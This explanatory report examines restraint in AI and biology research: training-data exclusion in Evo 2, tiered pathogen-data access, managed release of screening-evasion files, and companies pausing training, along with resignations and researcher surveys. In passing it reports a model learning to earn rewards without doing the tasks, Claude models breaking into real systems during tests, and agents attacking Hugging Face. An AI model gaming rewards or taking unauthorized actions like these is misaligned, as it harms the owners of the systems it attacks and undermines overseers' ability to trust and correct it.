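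MegaSyn is a commercial product, so the company also had a business reason to withhold its method. That reason cannot explain the cuts by the editor and reviewers, or the decision not to continue the research. The publicity brought benefits. Ekins lists briefings for the White House and others, a call from the FBI, and companies that wanted to discuss business. He has since asked about the publication, "should it have even happened?", and recommends that researchers weigh benefits and risks before they start.

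### The viruses missing from Evo

Researchers can publish a model but limit its abilities by leaving some data out of its training. The nonprofit Arc Institute did this with researchers from Stanford, the chipmaker Nvidia and elsewhere when they built Evo 2. The model learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on 9.3 trillion letters from across the living world. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, and it can write new sequences as long as a small genome.

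In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data, as they had for the first Evo model. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". But the Evo 2 paper mentions removing only viruses, and one of the team's demonstrations used the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects humans.

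The team checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways. First, they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next letter, and found it was high for viruses that infect eukaryotes. Second, they compared the model's predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses with laboratory measurements and found no correlation. Third, they tried to make the model write proteins from human viruses, and the results were effectively random.

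These tests are better evidence than most developers give for a safeguard, because they show that the model lacked the ability rather than that it refused to use it. The difference matters with open weights, because users who run a model on their own machines can remove its refusals and filters. Brixi and colleagues acknowledged that training the model further for a particular task might get around the exclusion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found such training could restore some of the missing ability.

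The team said it wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design or alter dangerous human viruses. Experts had warned of misuse after the first Evo came out, and some of them helped plan the exclusion for Evo 2. The motive looks sincere, since the team published the weights, the training code and the rest of the dataset, which gave competitors nearly everything they could want. The exclusion also made the model less useful to scientists who study these viruses to prevent disease.

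The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, also left out viral proteins, and their model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses.

### Five levels for pathogen data

When one developer excludes data from training, others can still download the same data and train on it. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some "make their best guess".

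In February 2026, Pannu and others proposed limiting access to a small part of the data itself. They set out the idea in the journal *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues, who include Pannu, describe five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | What the data covers | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
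| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses what |
| 2 | Traits such as the ability to cross between species, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
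| 4 | Changes that make a virus more dangerous than known natural forms, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Scientists would use data from the top two levels in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can run code on the data but cannot take the data away. Staff would check the results before release. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. Training a large model would be harder, because the environment would need far more computing power and would have to stop users from removing the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

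The rules would cover only new data. Researchers would choose a level before collecting anything, using published definitions, and a local or regional committee would check their choice by a fixed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Researchers could appeal to another independent body. The rules would apply to companies as well as scientists with government grants.

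Bloomfield and colleagues designed this partly because of problems with earlier controls. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees that decide who may see human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that they had little ability to appeal.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Four of them co-wrote the *Science* article. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but the endorsement at the anniversary does not show that the others agree with these five levels or with the proposed board.

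A University of Virginia researcher praised the plan but asked, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Drug companies began work on vaccines shortly after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant and continuing outbreak. This exemption meets much of the objection, but data is also valuable in the first days, before anyone knows how significant an outbreak will be. The exemption would work better if somebody had the authority to apply it immediately.

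Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), supports access in tiers but considers it an open question whether the controls must cover only data on human pathogens or much more. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own plan. They assume that a model needs laboratory data on what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to learn the most dangerous things, but some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread. If larger models can learn enough this way, the plan would put its strictest controls on the wrong data.

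The plan is also politically difficult. Congress would have to create the board, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules because data published in one country is available everywhere. Axios contrasted it with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI on huge scientific datasets.

### Asking for the sensitive files

Researchers can control access for a single paper without waiting for a law. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a study in *Science* of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for sequences that resemble known hazards. The team tested whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that the software would miss, and some versions got past it. The researchers worked with the software's makers to improve detection before publishing, but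 the improved software still missed some.

In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz describe the wider effort by people from several sectors. They call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

Other researchers needed the paper's data and code to check the result and improve screening, but the same files could show someone how to evade the screening. The team therefore published the findings and a general account of the methods, and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

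Anyone who wants the files applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, institution and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use the material. The files are tiered by risk, so an applicant can get access to only the less sensitive ones. The arrangement also allows material to be made public once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

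The IBBIS scheme for reviewing applicants is much more careful than googling their names, as researchers often did in 2019. It also keeps Microsoft from deciding alone who may check its work, although the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme. The remaining risk is that reviewers turn down capable scientists from little-known institutions. A public count of applications and refusals would help show whether this happens.

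Others want to extend this approach beyond the files behind one paper. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to the tools, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and AI tools in its pandemic-preparedness system.

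### Could the rest of AI copy this?

Excluding data works best when the dangerous material is easy to identify and the model is still useful without it. Viruses that infect eukaryotes are a labelled category in genetic databases, and Evo 2 can still be used to study human genes without having trained on them. Exclusion works less well for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Removing texts about persuasion would not make a model less persuasive, since it learns to persuade from ordinary writing.

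Developers can also exclude some information from general language models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes the study *Deep Ignorance*, in which the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered risky biological information out of a model's training data. The researchers found that this could build protection into the model from the start. But the filtered subject was again biology, so the result is little evidence about abilities spread throughout the data. A model that can search the web may also find what its developers removed.

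Other AI researchers could more easily adopt managed access to files. Those who study AI hacking agents could publish their measurements and deposit the attack code with an outside custodian. Many papers on these agents already omit the code without citing security as the reason. With a deposit, readers would know that the code exists, why they cannot download it and whom to ask for it. A small research group could not easily provide the money and expert reviewers a custodian would need, but a conference or a large funder could pay for one to serve a whole field.

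This approach would be hardest to apply to general methods for training stronger models. A biosecurity committee can ask whether an applicant works on vaccines or DNA screening. For a training method, the best-qualified applicants would often work for rival companies, and the developer would have a commercial reason to refuse even careful ones. If the developer let an independent custodian decide, outsiders would have good evidence that its concern was safety. So far, companies have usually kept that decision for themselves, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

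Trump and colleagues fear that biology could move in the same direction. They accept that developers may restrict a dangerous model for a time, but want developers to say publicly what ability caused the concern, who may test the model and what has to happen before the restriction ends. They also want public-health laboratories and scientists in the regions most likely to suffer from an outbreak to have access. They warn that without these conditions the restriction could become "a private gatekeeping system dressed in the language of safety".

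## Which projects have AI researchers refused, stopped or left?

The developers of Evo 2 left some viruses out of its training data but still finished the model. Other AI researchers have given up more by turning down a contract, stopping before they built a larger model, or quitting a job. But an employer can usually give the work to someone else, and a rival may already be doing it.

### Military work and surveillance

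In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google had a contract to help, and in April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

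Google worked on Maven until then, and other companies continued the work afterwards. One was Palantir, a data-analysis firm that works closely with armies and intelligence agencies. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system. The protest changed who did the work and perhaps how fast it went, but the Pentagon continued the project.

A week after its decision on Maven, Google published AI principles. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but left itself free to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the government certifications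 it needed. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI, and in 2022 it chose Google as one of four suppliers for the replacement.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Many of the employees who objected in 2018 had done so on moral grounds, which do not depend on what other countries build. But only Google could enforce the pledge, and the company dropped it when its view of the competition changed.

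Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast and widely used program for finding objects in images and video, and published its code. In February 2020 he said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers published YOLOv4. Redmon's decision ended his own contributions to the field, but anyone could still build on what he had already released.

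### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers, formed in 2020 to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion, but it did not build a model the size of GPT-3. A member who posts online as cfoster0 said the group stopped there partly to avoid racing. The group also relied on donated computing power, so it might not have been able to build a model nine times as large anyway.

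Other groups soon released models of GPT-3's size. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model with 175 billion parameters, and in July a large collaboration organised by Hugging Face published BLOOM, with 176 billion, for anyone to download. EleutherAI's decision delayed an open model of that size by a few months at most. It may have affected the group itself more, since members could spend their time studying models instead of enlarging them.

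### OpenAI promises to withhold scaling

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). Scaling means training AI with more and more computing power, which he considers the main source of progress. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

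Pachocki reasoned that large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. A model that behaves well in situations like those it met in training may behave badly in new ones, and researchers have no satisfactory theory that predicts when it will. They have to rely on monitoring the model's behavior, which gets harder as models improve. He therefore expected progress to depend more and more on how far developers could trust their monitoring.

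He saw defence as the strongest reason to continue quickly, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and protect against rogue agents. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki did not say what would make withholding necessary, who would decide or how outsiders would find out. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, but until they do, OpenAI decides for itself whether to withhold. OpenAI also has a strong reason to continue. Pachocki wrote that it directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

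OpenAI was scaling when he made the promise. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, nine days before the essay. OpenAI could say that withholding was not yet needed, so this doesn't break the promise, but it shows how loosely "as needed" can be read. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, but it had already trained that model, so the decision isn't an example of withheld scaling either.

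Another difficulty is that work on other models can grow when a company restricts one, as OpenAI's own figures show. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to more secure computing environments because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

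OpenAI meant to contain Astra, and a restriction can do that without leaving any machines idle. But it wouldn't necessarily slow the company's overall progress. If OpenAI held back one large training run and gave the computing power to several smaller ones, it could keep its promise and still improve its methods nearly as fast.

### Training that Anthropic stopped or delayed

For years, Anthropic said it would never train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a nonbinding framework. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats*.

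Yet Anthropic interrupted or delayed its training several times that year. The first three cases in the table, from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), concern the simulated tasks, called environments, that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. The last concerns pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

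| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or delayed | Its reason | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | It threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks | Training, from a copy saved before the problem |
| April | All changes to its training environments, for about a month | It was making environments faster than it could check them | Repairs to the existing environments |
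| Summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests | Other training, and most of the paused work by 31 August |
| November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first | Sales of its current models |

The stops in February and April are weak evidence of restraint because, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, a company that cared only about its product might have done the same. In April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including some broken tasks. Both stops still delayed the company's work, and it believes the repairs made its models less dangerous.

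Anthropic's summer pause was a reaction to harm, and so was OpenAI's two-week pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

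The November delay is better evidence, because no accident forced it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed it on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said it had therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

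*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing two other delays. Anthropic had postponed the launch of some new models until it could better detect misuse, and it had limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

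Amodei also promised that Anthropic would delay pretraining again if it was not satisfied by January. The company would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considered the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers usually take months between models, so a two-week wait will mainly test whether the company can follow such a rule.

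Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, and that Anthropic would be throwing away trust for a small gain. These replies make a complete fake unlikely, but they don't show that the machines stood idle. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish figures like OpenAI's on how it used its computing power.

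Anthropic also risked less because it had already raised its money when Amodei announced the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company went public on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion. The delay would still hurt the company if a competitor got ahead, and the new shareholders can now complain about it.

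### Would it help for one company to stop?

Amodei does not want Anthropic to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and the benefits are great. If he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, he writes, the company would stop. For now he relies on a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits and customers with it, and so pushes competitors to copy it. He admits to a tension in this plan, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

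A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical argument for continuing. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a less careful company does, then Anthropic would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that others would stop too. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and Anthropic's stopping would bring one about with probability *q*. Stopping is then better if 0.6 + 0.35*q* > 0.8, that is, if *q* is above about 57%. But if Anthropic's own chance of success is 65% instead of 80%, *q* needs to be only about 14%. These figures are invented, and the answer depends mostly on how much safer Anthropic really is than its rivals, which its own employees are badly placed to judge impartially.

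Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks six weeks would be only a start, because making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

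The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that it draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks persuading others to copy them would not make up for the extra speed. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can still influence others from second place, which supports part of Mowshowitz's argument. Amodei's best reply is that a company far behind would have had no important training run to delay.

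### Research that would make models harder to read

Researchers rarely announce that they have given up a research direction for safety reasons. The closest case is an appeal from July 2025, in which researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to treat any loss of readability in a model's written reasoning as a drawback when deciding how to build and train it. The appeal did not commit anyone to abandoning any work. A year later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely on such reasoning less and less.

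### People who resigned

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He was 75 and had also thought about retiring. He did not accuse Google of acting irresponsibly. Google continued its AI work after he left and released the first of its Gemini models that December.

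Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

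Coxon wanted the American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions, but he did not tell every one of them to quit.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

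David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The article also reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

None of these departures is known to have stopped a project. A large company can replace one researcher, and Coxon's former employers kept working on stronger models. When Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical staff in November, it took far more labour away from capabilities work than all the resignations described here combined. Outsiders can't tell whether Coxon's warning contributed to that decision.

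### Should worried researchers stay?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He addressed his letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), to those he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

The usual objection to leaving is that when the most cautious people go, less cautious people make the decisions. Suppose ten people decide whether to launch a model and six of them want to wait. If three of those six resign, the four who want to launch outnumber the three who don't. People who leave also can no longer see what the company is doing. Anthropic could throw away three days of Mythos Preview's training only after somebody inside the company noticed that the model was cheating.

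Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that employees have and the public lacks. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the belief that one's own company or country must win the race, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

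Bengio's other reason is personal. By his own account, he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. A researcher who stays to exert influence may be deceiving themselves in the same way, since believing they are needed also lets them keep an interesting and well-paid job. Bengio's experience doesn't show that any particular person is doing this, but it does show that a very capable scientist can.

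He also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that will not deceive people and will respect their safety instructions. Canada and Germany have promised it more than $200 million, but he writes that it lacks time and people. LawZero gives researchers somewhere to go, which partly answers the objection that leaving wastes their skills, but it also makes the letter a recruitment appeal.

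The strength of Bengio's case depends on the researcher's job. Pretraining researchers make models more capable through their daily work, and have to weigh that against whatever influence they gain by staying. Most of them have little say over launches or training dates, so his case is strong for them. It is weaker for a safety researcher who can get a training run stopped, because their daily work does less to speed up the race and a replacement might be less willing to object.

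Safety researchers can also leave without losing all their influence. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he was moving to METR because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Anthropic has given some outside evaluators, including METR's staff, access similar to that of its own employees. These evaluators may see much of what Benton saw at Anthropic, without working for the company they are judging. But Anthropic gives that access voluntarily and could withdraw it, which is one reason Amodei wants the law to require it.

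Employees can also stay and organise, as Google's did over Maven. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter within hours. The signatories had their employers' support but wanted a mechanism that no single company could provide, whereas Google, though reluctant, could meet the Maven protesters' demand alone and did so in two months.

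## What do researchers say about their own restraint, in AI and in other sciences?

Resignations and open letters show the views of people willing to speak in public, but social scientists have to ask everyone else. In AI, they have mostly asked researchers what they approve of and what they would do in hypothetical situations. In other sciences, they have also asked what researchers actually gave up, and found that many had changed or dropped work, more often to avoid trouble for themselves than to protect others.

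### What AI researchers approved of in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, when OpenAI had released three sizes of GPT-2 and was still withholding the largest. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

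Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, though only 20% agreed strongly. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to agree. Those who agreed were endorsing a serious discussion, not a decision to withhold anything.

The survey also covered how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each person rated three of them on a six-point scale, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The share choosing the strictest answer was 84% for a high-level description of the method and 22% for the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share code, data and models. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

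OpenAI acted fairly consistently with these views when it published a paper on GPT-2 at once but withheld the largest model. The 22% figure doesn't mean the other 78% wanted models withheld, though. Some may have been thinking of a company's property or the work involved in sharing, and the six answers don't separate those reasons from fear of misuse.

Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Far fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or military logistics (6%).

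Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents of autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. Of these, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who said they would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, and those who said they would speak out publicly made up 25%.

The 31% combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Very few of the Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven resigned, although Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google gave in before most of them had to decide whether to leave.

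The low response rate could also have skewed the results. If supporters of pre-publication review were twice as likely to answer as others, true support would be about 42%, not 59%. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying bias in the characteristics they could check, but respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their papers had been less influential. The results are therefore weaker evidence about researchers at large companies, who train most of the models that someone might consider withholding.

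### What has moved since then

The newer studies used different questions, so they can't show whether support for pre-publication review has risen or fallen. Zhang and colleagues could report only one trend, and it predates 2019. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety to have higher priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 68%, but the definition of AI safety changed between the two surveys.

In 2020 *Nature* surveyed researchers about the ethics of facial recognition. Some were worried about their field, while others saw no problem with academic studies.

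In a larger survey, published in 2025, AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% of the 3,718 respondents named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, and a much larger one about how people use models after release. Misuse is also the reason developers have most often given for withholding a model. But researchers can worry about misuse and still think governments or users should prevent it.

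Tech Brew (2025) reported other results from the same survey. Among industry researchers, 25% thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. This may be because believing that others will do the work anyway weakens restraint, or because people who want fast progress find it comforting to call it inevitable.

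Support for openness in one area is also weak evidence of support for it in another. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) is about whether outsiders should be able to see how a conference reviews its papers. A researcher could favour open reviewing and still want to keep a dangerous model private.

The most useful recent evidence on secrecy comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier developers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and deliberately looked for a range of opinions, so the proportions holding each view don't represent the field.

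Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve for internal use the AI systems that are good at programming or research. In a stricter count in the same paper, 20 gave a clear answer about models able to speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company.

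The interviewees' reasons were mostly commercial:

| Why a company would keep the model internal | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce and worth more when used for the company's own research | 10 |
| Release could spread the capability to others | 6 |

Even the last reason is partly commercial. Some interviewees meant that others might use the technology irresponsibly, but one gave the example of rivals training their own models on the released model's answers. Commercial pressure can also favor release. A startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive," and researchers in ten interviews said companies would have to release their models to earn revenue and satisfy investors.

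In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers ought to share. By 2025, many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep the most valuable systems to themselves, and few thought safety would be the main reason. These were predictions about companies, not accounts of work the interviewees had refused or withheld themselves. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set red lines (limits that trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them), but almost all favoured more transparency.

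### What computer science students say and where they apply

One recent study did compare what people in computing said with what they did. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Participants first listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. The survey then asked how they felt about their work serving the military, invading privacy or causing other kinds of harm. If someone had applied to a company linked to one of their concerns, the survey pointed this out and asked about it.

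Of the six listed factors, pay ranked first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns ranked last, at 5.01. Most respondents (65%) had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. Among those whose applications conflicted with their concerns, only 55% said learning about the company's conduct made them less likely to apply there.

The others gave reasons familiar from arguments about AI. Some said the company would hire someone else. Others thought every large company did such things, or that managers and legislators were responsible. Many said it depended on the particular project, which is reasonable, since an engineer who works on a company's email service contributes little to its military contracts. Some needed any job they could get, and one wrote that they would take internships "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

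The students also underestimated how many others in their field shared their concerns. About 30% were concerned about military use of their work, but only 17% thought this was the usual view in their field. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but only 1% thought their field was. If AI researchers make the same mistake, some may keep quiet about their concerns with a project because they wrongly expect no support.

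The sample was small and made up of volunteers, most of whom were looking for a first job. Experienced AI researchers can choose between employers much more easily, so the results from Abdalla and colleagues don't show how often those researchers turn down work. But the results are a good reason to discount what people say they would do when the choice is hypothetical.

### How scientists learn what to avoid

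For a study published in *Science* in 2005, sociologist Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 scientists about knowledge that was too sensitive or controversial to produce. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* lists the scientists' seven fields, which include neuroscience, genetics, sociology and research on drugs and alcohol. About half said formal limits such as laws and funding rules constrained them, and more said unwritten rules did, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*.

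HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005) reported that 42% of the scientists interviewed had faced censure for their own work. Several had chosen to study yeast or mice instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights groups.

Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, used the same interviews to show that scientists learn which research is off limits mainly from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One alcohol researcher described a colleague who had studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. A state agency withdrew the funding when officials found out, and the colleague left the field. Nobody had banned the topic, but people who heard the story knew to avoid it.

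Scientists then apply these lessons to new cases before anyone objects. One researcher knew that cocaine users were more likely to stay off drugs if they received vouchers for negative drug tests. His group repeatedly discussed studying this and decided against it. No one had complained, but he imagined the story on the front page of the local newspaper.

Such guesses can be wrong. A microbiologist said that nobody "in their right mind" would apply for money to study the genetics of race, but Kempner and colleagues point out that other scientists were interested in the subject. A researcher who relies on stories may therefore avoid work that would have caused no trouble.

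The same people strongly supported free inquiry in principle. Twenty-eight of the 41 agreed that scientists should seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal and social implications. Thirty-seven opposed letting a journal reject a paper because its results clashed with society's norms. Yet 39% said that they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it contradicted accepted ideas in their own discipline.

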